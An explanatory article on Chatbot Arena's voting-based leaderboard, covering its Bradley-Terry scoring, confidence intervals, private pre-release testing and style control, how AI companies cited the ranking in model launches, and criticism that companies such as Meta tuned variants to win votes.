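# Chatbot Arena rankings in AI model launches, and the criticism that they became a target

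## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two unnamed AI chatbots the same question, read the answers side by side and vote for the better one. The site's operators use the votes to calculate a score for each model (the trained program behind a chatbot) and publish the scores as a leaderboard. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, opened the site in April 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it. Soon after the site opened, AI companies began to quote the ranking when they announced new models, and critics later argued that the companies were building models to suit the ranking. Readers need to know how the score is calculated and how large a lead must be to mean much before they can judge either the announcements or the criticism.

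### One battle

Each comparison on the site is called a battle. The user types a prompt on any subject. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they offer no ready-made questions because they want prompts that resemble real use. Software picks two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers without names. The user votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws a new pair.

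Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between two answers instead of giving a mark out of ten, because thousands of strangers can each state a preference but won't share a grading scale. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Users can also pick the two models themselves, but those votes don't count.

A model's replies can reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues filter out chats that contain names such as GPT or Anthropic. They also compare each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flag users whose voting pattern is too improbable. Each vote records which answer one person preferred on one question, and nobody checks whether that answer was correct unless the voter does.

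### From Elo to Bradley-Terry, and from LMSYS to Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) contains the first leaderboard, published on 3 May 2023, about a week after the Arena's launch. It ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B came first with 1169 points, and a model from Stability AI came last with 858.

Those points were Elo ratings, which chess federations have used for decades. Every player has a rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. After the game, each rating moves by K × (actual result − predicted result), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points, and a win over a much weaker one adds almost nothing.

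LMSYS stopped using Elo in December 2023 and gave its reasons in a post that month, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo gives recent games more weight because chess players improve and decline, but a fixed version of an AI model mostly stays the same. LMSYS also had a record of every battle, so it didn't need to update ratings one game at a time. The Elo scores had varied a good deal, and the team had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders to steady them.

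Chatbot Arena replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Like Elo, it uses the gap between two ratings to predict how often one competitor will beat the other, but it treats each competitor's strength as fixed and estimates all the strengths together. It chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 battles, with no other evidence, A is rated about 70 points higher. The method can also compare two models that have never met by using their results against shared opponents. Many launch announcements kept calling the result an "Elo" score, though strictly it has not been one since that December.

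Chatbot Arena moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents the move as a way to give the project more independence. The team became a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million a month later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. In January 2026 the company shortened its name to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users. LMSYS said in 2024 that the site was funded only by unconditional gifts, but Arena now sells evaluations, and its customers include developers of the models it ranks.

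### What a gap in scores means

If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At d = 0 the formula gives 50%. At d = 400 it gives odds of ten to one. The gaps that turn up in launch announcements are usually far smaller than that:

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-rated model wins | Wins minus losses in 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
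| 5 points | 50.7% | 14 |
| 24 points | 53.4% | 69 |
| 40 points | 55.7% | 115 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 280 |

Strictly, each percentage is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 200 points to every model's score would leave them all unchanged, so a score of 1500 has no meaning on its own.

The top models' scores are much closer together than they were on the first leaderboard, where the leader was 87 points ahead of second place and could expect to win 62% of battles between the two. On 22 November 2026, with 427 models and 9.2 million votes, Arena (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1520, a gap that gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51%. The tenth model scored 1501, so voters comparing it with Carbon would still prefer it about 46% of the time.

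### Confidence intervals and ties

With a limited number of votes, chance alone can push a score up or down. The leaderboard therefore gives each score a confidence interval, which appears as a "±" after it. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the company's published ranking code, computes intervals at the 95% level: if the same voting took place many times over, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. In mid-November 2026, shortly before another Google model joined the list, the top four on Arena were these:

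| Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

Arena calls the last column the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have a top above the bottom of its own. Carbon's true score could be as low as 1516 and Argon's as high as 1527, so either could have been ahead of the other, and Meta's model could also have been first.

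Arena defines ties broadly, counting two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule Carbon ties with Claude Opus 5.5, because both could be in third place, even though the bottom of Carbon's interval (1516) is above the top of Opus's (1513). Comparing the intervals directly is a better way to check a launch claim. If they overlap, the votes may not show which model is better, but that doesn't prove the models are equal.

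Halving an interval takes four times as many votes. For a model that wins about half its battles, the formula gives an interval of roughly ±22 points after 1,000 votes, ±10 after 4,300 and ±5 after 20,000, close to the intervals shown on the leaderboard. A first score based on 1,000 votes is therefore uncertain by nearly as much as the gap between first and tenth place.

### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

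The intervals account only for random error from having a limited number of votes. Even narrow intervals can mislead if the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model fail. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, sets out those assumptions.

The ranking depends partly on unbiased sampling, meaning that the battles in the calculation must fairly represent a model's battles. The site does not draw every pair equally often, and new or leading models may appear more. Chiang and colleagues therefore give less weight to votes on pairs that were more likely to be selected. Arena maintains that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the sampling. Reweighting addresses which pairs the site draws, but it cannot restore results that someone chose not to publish or make up for thin data. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards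 can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when models had even numbers of comparisons, and warned that a newcomer could look stronger than it is. Readers can best guard against that mistake by checking whether a model's score has a wide interval.

The model also needs stable conditions. Singh and colleagues point out that if Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, one can rank Tom above Ronald at chess but not at tennis. The Arena's prompts have changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models under a changing mix of tasks and withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking changed.

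In December 2023, the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201, while the June version that had replaced it scored 1152. Users may have preferred the older version, or the gap may have arisen because the two had mostly been judged by different voters in different months and the older one had never been compared with the newest models. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back online, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

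Finally, a chain of battles must link every model to every other. If two groups of models never faced each other, the votes would determine the rating gaps within each group but not the gap between the groups. Retiring old models too quickly can leave fewer links between the remaining models.

### Testing under code names

Companies often enter unreleased versions of their models, called private variants, in battles under code names to see how voters respond to them. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) reports more than 300 of these pre-release evaluations by April 2025.

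LMSYS (2024) published its policy on such tests on 1 March 2024 and revised it that May. The passage on unreleased models predates the revision, as the programmer Simon Willison quoted it word for word on 30 April (Willison, 2024). Under the policy, LMSYS adds an unreleased model with an anonymous label and keeps it in battles until its rating settles "or until the model provider withdraws it". LMSYS then sends the company the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and takes the model down. Only publicly available models may appear on the leaderboard.

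Chatbot Arena publishes a public model's score once the rating has settled, but it gives a private variant's score only to the company. The 2024 policy sets no limit on the number of variants and does not mention testing several before a release. A mid-2025 version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, adds a sentence allowing every provider to do this, as far as the system's capacity allows.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), keep that permission and add safeguards. A test needs at least 1,000 votes. If a company releases a model after an anonymous test, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. A company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

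### Goodhart's law and three ways it could apply

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Singh and colleagues cite his remark along with its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." On the Arena, the regularity is that models that win votes also tend to be better to use. Companies that chase the ranking could weaken this regularity in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

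A company can train a model to give the kinds of answers voters like. If voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted or flattering answers, the model can gain points without becoming more accurate. Arena partly corrects for this with style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. A score raised by such answers would still accurately reflect voters' preferences, and more votes would only confirm it, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of general quality.

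Testing many private variants and releasing the top scorer, called best-of-N selection, raises the released model's score even without special training, partly through luck. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model and each collects 1,000 votes, the best of the ten will score about 17 points above the model's true strength on average. New votes after the release will erase that gain. If the variants really differ, some of the advantage will last, because the company has picked the one that Arena voters like best. Singh and colleagues argue that such selection has distorted the leaderboard.

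Companies can also train on the Arena's prompts, since a company that serves its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it. New questions arrive daily, so memorising answers is hard, but training on earlier prompts can still help if people keep asking similar things. In 2024, LMSYS gave this risk as a reason for sharing only a fifth of its data. A model that improves on prompts like the Arena's but not on other tests would be a sign of such training.

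## How AI companies cited the ranking when they launched models

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta all cited the Chatbot Arena ranking in posts introducing new models. Some companies quoted the result of the model they were releasing, and others quoted that of an earlier or specially tuned version. Most of the leads they advertised were so small that voters would have preferred the runner-up in more than four out of ten head-to-head comparisons.

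### Why companies cited it

Without the Arena, a company launching a model relies mostly on fixed tests with known answers. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, a blog post of August 2025, describes two problems with such tests. A model trained on internet text may remember an answer instead of working it out, and a test no longer distinguishes between models once their scores get close to 100%. Scores were already close together in xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), where Grok-2 and six competing models all scored between 85.7% and 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

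Companies also run many of these tests themselves. OpenAI says in a footnote to *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) that it measured its own model with its own software and gave each competitor the highest of up to three available figures. That rule favours the competitors, but readers still have to trust OpenAI's measurements.

The Arena avoids much of this. Its judges don't work for the company and don't know whose answer they are reading. They bring new questions, and competing models answer the same prompts. xAI runs similar comparisons in-house, where people it calls AI Tutors pick the better of two answers. But Grok writes both answers, so the results don't measure it against Claude or GPT. The blogger Zvi writes in *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day* that people ask harder questions as models improve, so the Arena gets harder over time, unlike a fixed test.

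Some independent observers agreed. The technology journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison quoted in July 2024, thought that sites like the Arena were a better way to judge new chatbots than benchmarks, because the votes reflect what a chatbot is like to use.

### Claude 3 and the press

By March 2024 a change at the top of the leaderboard was enough for a news story. On 27 March Willison linked to an article in Ars Technica, a technology news site, headlined "The king is dead", which reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had passed OpenAI's GPT-4 for the first time. Willison told the site he found it reassuring that the best models now came from a company other than OpenAI, but noted that GPT-4 was more than a year old.

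The publicity in this case came from journalists, some weeks after Anthropic released the model. It is less clear how much Anthropic used the ranking in its own launch posts.

### The anonymous chatbot that became GPT-4o

On 29 April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the Arena with no developer named. Willison tried it that day and found its answers as good as those of GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, and sometimes better. Its hidden instructions described it as ChatGPT, and he guessed that OpenAI was previewing a new release. He called the secrecy "both entertaining and infuriating", since crowds were testing a model without knowing basic facts such as how much text it could accept.

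Futurism suggested that the model's appearance might have been a marketing stunt. Willison had complained that such a stunt would not suit a neutral testing site, and LMSYS confirmed in response that it had partnered with developers. About a week after the model appeared, an error message from OpenAI's servers revealed that it belonged to OpenAI. By then it was running as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and users could encounter it only in random battles.

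OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo on standard tests of English text and code, but did not mention the Arena. The same day, OpenAI employee William Fedus confirmed on Twitter that the company had been testing a version of GPT-4o on the Arena, and posted a chart with that version in first place.

Zvi reports Fedus's explanation for why Arena gaps might understate a model's progress. If GPT-4 Turbo already answers a question perfectly, a stronger model can't give a more correct answer, so the voter has to choose on style, which limits how often the stronger model can win. Zvi saw another possibility, that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o to please voters, which would explain why it did so much better on the Arena than on automated tests. Fedus's argument is also awkward for anyone citing the ranking, because it implies that the score depends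 more on style as both models answer more questions perfectly.

### GPT-4o mini and Grok-2

OpenAI did cite the Arena two months later, when it introduced GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, on 18 July 2024. The opening paragraph of the announcement stated that the model beat GPT-4 "on chat preferences". In a footnote, OpenAI narrowed the claim to an earlier version of GPT-4o mini beating the January version of GPT-4 Turbo. It gave no score or margin, and GPT-4 Turbo was no longer its best model. The result would still have interested customers, because GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, while GPT-4o had launched at $5.

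Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok-2 on 13 August and wrote that an early version, tested as "sus-column-r", was outperforming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo on the leaderboard. LMSYS published the result the next day. Its post, reproduced in Maginative's *xAI launches Grok-2 models with image generation capabilities*, put the model in third place after more than 12,000 votes, "even matching GPT-4o".

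Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok-2 Beta Launched; Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* lists three models above Grok-2: the newest version of ChatGPT-4o, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the original GPT-4o. Grok-2 could still be third because Chatbot Arena ranks models by their confidence intervals. xAI's sentence was accurate, but it named a Claude model and an OpenAI model that GPT-4o had already overtaken, and left out all three models above Grok-2. The company did publish charts of the scores and of Grok-2's win rates.

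According to Beebom's *ChatGPT Got a Secret Update Last Week*, OpenAI ran a new version of ChatGPT-4o in ChatGPT for a week before announcing it, and the model retook first place on Chatbot Arena with 1314 points. Beebom noted that companies were increasingly testing models on the Arena under strange names and then deploying them without release notes. For some updates, the public learned more from the ranking than from the developer.

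### Three leaders in a week

In November 2024 Google and OpenAI repeatedly overtook each other for first place. Google's gemini-exp-1114, released on 14 November, took the lead, and then OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest (2024-11-20) overtook it. Google had regained first place with gemini-exp-1121 by 22 November, when Willison wrote about the exchange. On 6 December he found another Google model, gemini-exp-1206, in first place.

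The leading models were probably close in strength, so a modest update from either company was enough to change the order. The three changes in those weeks are unlikely to mean that a different company had become better at AI each time. Both companies also entered versions that customers could not rely on for long. Google labelled its models experimental. OpenAI's "latest" referred to whichever version ChatGPT was using, and Willison later warned developers that it could change without notice.

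The size of the gains was also easy to misread. Coagulopath's blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o* compares the November version, rated 1360, with the first GPT-4o, rated 1285, and concludes that voters would prefer the newer one 70% of the time. The standard Elo formula gives 61% for a 75-point gap.

### Grok 3 and the 1400 mark

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published on 19 February, puts the Arena in its first paragraph. xAI claimed leading performance in "real-world user preferences" on the strength of a score of 1402. Further down, it explained that an early version with the code name "chocolate" had come first in every category on the leaderboard. It also said that Grok 3 was still in training.

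Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI* reported that Grok 3 was the first model to reach 1400. It listed the previous leader, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 1385, with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1377 and its reasoning model o1 at 1353. Grok 3's score of 1402 put it 17 points ahead of second place. A lead of that size is enough to win about 52% of battles against the second-place model, whether or not the score passes 1400.

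Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spent about two hours with Grok 3 and placed it, with its reasoning mode on, around the level of OpenAI's strongest models and slightly above Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. That assessment fits a narrow lead. The score also held up two months later, when a preview version dated 24 February stood at 1402 after nearly 15,000 votes.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a "significant margin"

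Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced in *Gemini 2.5* that the model had entered the leaderboard at number one "by a significant margin". He also explained, as other companies mostly did not, that the leaderboard "measures human preferences" and that the result pointed to a capable model with "high-quality style". He cited separate tests for reasoning, mathematics and code.

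On 17 April Willison posted a picture of the top of the leaderboard, which makes it possible to check the margin:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental (Google) | 1439 | +7/−5 | 9,013 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 26 March version (OpenAI) | 1407 | +6/−6 | 8,261 |
| Grok 3, preview (xAI) | 1402 | +5/−3 | 14,849 |
| GPT-4.5, preview (OpenAI) | 1398 | +5/−6 | 14,520 |
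| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview (Google) | 1392 | +10/−13 | 3,325 |

Gemini's interval lies well above all the others, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and in that sense the margin was significant. A 32-point lead over ChatGPT-4o means winning about 55% of battles against it. The other four models shared second place, so any of their developers could have advertised that rank. The version on the leaderboard also had the same name and date as the one developers could use, which supports Google's claim.

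No Anthropic model was among these five, so in spring 2025 Anthropic had little reason to advertise the ranking.

Google kept citing the Arena as it updated the model. In May, Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* that 2.5 Pro ranked first on all of LMArena's leaderboards and on WebDev Arena, the same team's site where users compare web apps built by two models. Its WebDev score of 1415 comes from a separate set of battles, so it can't be compared with 1439. In June, Google advertised a 24-point gain for a further update, which corresponds to beating the previous version in about 53% of battles.

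### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, with open weights, so anyone could download and run them. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that Maverick offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simon Willison was impressed, but later said he regretted not reading the small print.

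People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the model on the Arena, even with Meta's recommended settings. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the Arena score the release's flagship result and pointed out that it came from a different model. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta had disclosed in fine print that the tested version was "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch was the first to report this. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

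Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement that Willison reproduced that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and that Meta's reading of the policy did not match what LMArena expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and said it would update its policy to prevent similar confusion.

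The Decoder reported on 12 April that the downloadable version of Maverick had ranked 32nd. By 17 April, the experimental version no longer appeared near the top of the leaderboard, where its score of 1417 would have placed it second.

Whether Meta broke the rules is debatable. The Verge judged that it had not explicitly done so, but LMArena's policy reserved the public leaderboard for publicly available models, and the experimental Maverick was not one. LMArena listed it anyway, so the site shared responsibility for the misleading rank. The written confirmation that Arena now requires directly addresses this problem.

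Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on the Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on the answers to standard tests. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to early problems in the software running the models.

A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more directly on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that "it was relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that would rank near the top. Willison published the remarks on 1 May. Zuckerberg said the released version had no such tuning and so ranked lower. He described many benchmarks as easy to game and too narrow to reflect how ordinary people use Meta's products. As an example of the Arena's limits, he cited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet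 3.7, which he considered a great model even though it was nowhere near the top. He said Meta would now pay more attention to what its own users valued.

These remarks suited Meta because they presented the released model's poor result as a matter of priorities. They are also hard to reconcile with the company's decision to advertise the score of 1417. But the two results support his main point. Within weeks, the same community of voters ranked the experimental version of Maverick second and the released version 32nd. The obvious explanation is that Meta tuned the experimental version for voters, which agrees with the company's own account. However, Meta did not release that version, so outsiders couldn't check whether the two differed in other ways.

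### Gemini 3 and after

Google became more cautious in public about human voting in August 2025, when it launched Kaggle Game Arena, where AI models play one another at games, starting with chess. Google said that tests with human judges solve the problems of memorised answers and scores near 100%. But it said they also bring new difficulties because of the "inherent subjectivity of human preferences", whereas a game has a clear winner.

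Three months later, Google again featured the Arena prominently. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, published on 18 November, Pichai wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped LMArena for over six months. In the same post, Demis Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, who lead Google DeepMind's work on the models, announced "a breakthrough score of 1501 Elo" for Gemini 3 Pro. They put the score under a heading about state-of-the-art reasoning, next to science and mathematics test results. This time Google did not remind readers that the leaderboard measures preference and style.

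VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* adds that the score was preliminary and came from votes cast before the release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site used to publish the score of a model tested in advance once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast during testing. A launch score could therefore be based entirely on votes from before the launch, and LMArena did not indicate this on the leaderboard. LMArena now labels such scores "preliminary", but Google left the word out of its sentence about the 1501 score.

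Gemini 3 Pro was 17 points ahead of xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, which had come out hours earlier and stood at 1484. Grok 3 had the same lead when it passed 1400, and a lead of that size gives an expected win rate of about 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's 50-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives an expected win rate of about 57%, is a better measure of Google's progress.

It is not clear whether companies still cited the ranking in their autumn 2026 launches. Arena was still ranking their models, but it does so whether or not developers advertise the result. The Gemini 3 announcement shows that the practice continued for at least seven months after the Llama 4 episode.

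## What the founders say the ranking can and cannot show

The researchers who built Chatbot Arena claim less for it than many launch announcements do. Their main evidence is in the 2024 paper on the site by Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and nine others, including Hao Zhang of UC San Diego. In its slides that year for ICML, a machine-learning conference, LMSYS stated the aim more boldly, calling human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". An end-to-end metric measures the final result, not separate skills such as arithmetic or factual recall. In the slides' example, a voter spots a mistake in one answer and votes for the other, which is correct and well organised. The ranking's value depends a good deal on how often real voters do that.

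### How good the prompts and votes are

A ranking based on a narrow set of questions would be a poor measure of general use. To find out what people ask, LMSYS used software to group prompts with similar meanings and had GPT-4 Turbo label the groups. The 600 groups covered subjects from poetry to databases, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts.

LMSYS also checked whether the prompts could be used to distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. It took 30 prompts from each of several groups and had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A model's overall score therefore depends on what people ask, and the gap between these two models would shrink if more users asked about films.

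The most direct check compared users' votes with experts' judgments. LMSYS randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. UC Berkeley graduate students, acting as the experts, judged the answers again without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

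| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters agree with each expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

LMSYS considered this agreement high. It said experts disagreed with each other mostly because some questions had no single right answer. Voters agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with each other, and LMSYS attributed most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

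The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Two judges who each pick it more than 80% of the time will often agree by chance. Ignoring ties, chance alone would produce about 73% to 75% agreement in the Llama battles, and the voters' actual agreement with the experts was hardly higher. In the GPT-3.5 battles, chance would produce 67% to 71% agreement, and the actual agreement was more clearly above that.

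The votes were more reliable in total than individually. Both voters and experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-13B overall. Converted into Arena points, its lead was about 250 points among voters and 330 to 370 among experts. Careless voting seems to have narrowed a real gap without reversing it. But launch announcements usually concern models that are almost tied, and this check did not cover such pairs.

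### The limits the founders state

LMSYS expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models. It also warned that prompts typed into a chat page might not resemble the work of specialists, or of businesses that build a model into their own products. The study covered the helpfulness of answers but not their safety, so a high Arena score is no evidence that a model handles dangerous requests well.

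Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who led the Arena when it separated from LMSYS, also acknowledged this in *In the Arena*, a Latent Space podcast interview from autumn 2024. Chiang estimated that 20% to 30% of the questions came from developers. Angelopoulos said that surveys had also shown the users to be enthusiasts, and that the site did not claim to represent the world: "We represent the people that come and vote." He thought the Arena measured "a different kind of performance" and was not better than every other benchmark. A fixed test, he said, could be better for a narrow subject such as historical facts.

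Google went further than this in November 2025 when it put Gemini 3 Pro's Arena score under a heading about reasoning.

### Hao Zhang's group and the problem of reasoning

Zhang told Interconnects that the Arena almost failed for lack of support a few months after it opened. His group has since built tests meant to measure reasoning more directly, and he published them with students and colleagues.

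Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) make the case most fully in *GameArena*. Zhang is one of the seven authors, as is Ion Stoica of UC Berkeley, who also co-wrote the Arena paper. *GameArena* argues that Arena scores mix reasoning with style, because people tend to favour detailed, attractive answers. This claim relies on the Arena team's own research into style. The paper adds that users can ask anything, so the site cannot control what kind of reasoning a question requires.

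Their alternative is to have people play three games against a model:

- In Akinator, the player thinks of an object and the model tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions.
- In Taboo, the player tries to get the model to say a secret word, while the model tries to guess the word without saying it first.
- In Bluffing, the player makes a statement and the model asks up to five questions before deciding whether it is true.

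Besides counting wins, the researchers replayed each conversation and asked the model at every turn for its best guesses so far. A model that reasons well should list the right answer early. These lists are less reliable evidence than the wins, because the model writes them only when asked and they may not match how it chose its moves in the original game.

The group collected 2,240 game sessions with five models between July and September 2024. In Akinator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 55% of its games, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%, GPT-4o 49% and Llama 3.1 405B 44%, while Mistral Large 2 won 2%. The top three are hard to rank because their win rates had standard deviations of 11 to 17 percentage points across different wordings of the instructions.

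Hu and colleagues then compared their rankings with those of Chatbot Arena and of LiveBench, whose reasoning questions change every month. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| GameArena ranking | Tau with Chatbot Arena | Tau with LiveBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Akinator, wins | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Akinator, replays | 0.6 | 0.8 |
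| Taboo, wins | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Taboo, replays | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bluffing, wins | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bluffing, replays | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Five of the six rankings are closer to LiveBench than to Chatbot Arena, as the argument implies. The exception is the ranking by wins at Taboo, a game in which a model can avoid losing by refusing to answer.

However, five models make only ten pairs, and moving from 0.4 to 0.6 means the two rankings agree on one more pair. A random ordering of five models would reach 0.4 or higher about 24% of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence for the claim that the Arena measures something broader than reasoning.

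Angelopoulos and Chiang had evidence that better reasoning wins votes. They told Latent Space that OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, had taken a big lead, with significant gains in mathematics and technical questions. This is consistent with the more careful version of the GameArena argument, because although better reasoning can raise a model's score, a reader can't tell from the score alone whether reasoning was the cause.

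Hu and colleagues also obtained a week of the Arena's conversations, from 26 August to 1 September 2024, and found that only 4% included a vote. Of their own game sessions that week, 86.9% produced usable data. The comparison is biased towards the games, because they recruited their players through a service that finds study participants, while many Arena visitors come only for free access to chatbots. In a separate study of 100 people, over 70% liked the games and 45% enjoyed voting on the Arena.

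The people who vote may want different things from those who read the answers and leave, and collecting more votes from the same kind of person would not correct for that. A low voting rate doesn't make the confidence intervals wrong, however.

The group's next project, *Lmgame Bench*, used no human players. Hu, Huo and colleagues, again including Zhang, presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Models play six video games, including Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros. The researchers ranked eight models and found that the results correlated strongly with those of other reasoning tests, including mathematics and code.

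Games also have weaknesses as benchmarks. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom mystery, the models whose output was closest to the game's script also performed best, which suggests they had memorised it. The link weakened after the researchers changed the names and rewrote the background. They also trained a small model on Sokoban and Tetris, and it improved on other games and planning tasks. A company could therefore train for this benchmark too, although the skill gained would at least partly carry over to other tasks.

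### Style and what the adjustment can remove

Surge AI complains that Arena voters skim the answers and reward length and formatting. Surge sells human evaluation, so it gains if customers stop trusting votes by unpaid visitors. But the Arena's own team had already found that style affects the ranking.

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* addressed users' questions about why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models so low. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had entered the leaderboard in second place. LMSYS answered with style control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

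The method adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model. For every battle, LMSYS records how the two answers differ in length and in formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. It then fits this equation to all the votes at once:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a model's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Each c measures how strongly one feature of style sways voters. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone, as if the two answers in every battle had the same style.

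Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are always longer by the same amount. If votes across the whole site show that this much extra length would win 55% of battles between otherwise equal models, length accounts for 35 points of the lead. Style control would leave A with the remaining 35 points and predict that it would win 55% of battles if the answers were equally long.

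When LMSYS applied the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first with ChatGPT-4o. An announcement could therefore have reported a model's rank accurately even if the model owed part of that rank to longer, better-formatted answers.

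At the time, style control was an optional view. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that making it the default would impose the team's opinion on what should count, and asked, "why should our opinion be the one?" The interviewer replied that having no opinion was also an opinion. A ranking without style control favours companies whose models write long answers, so neither version is neutral.

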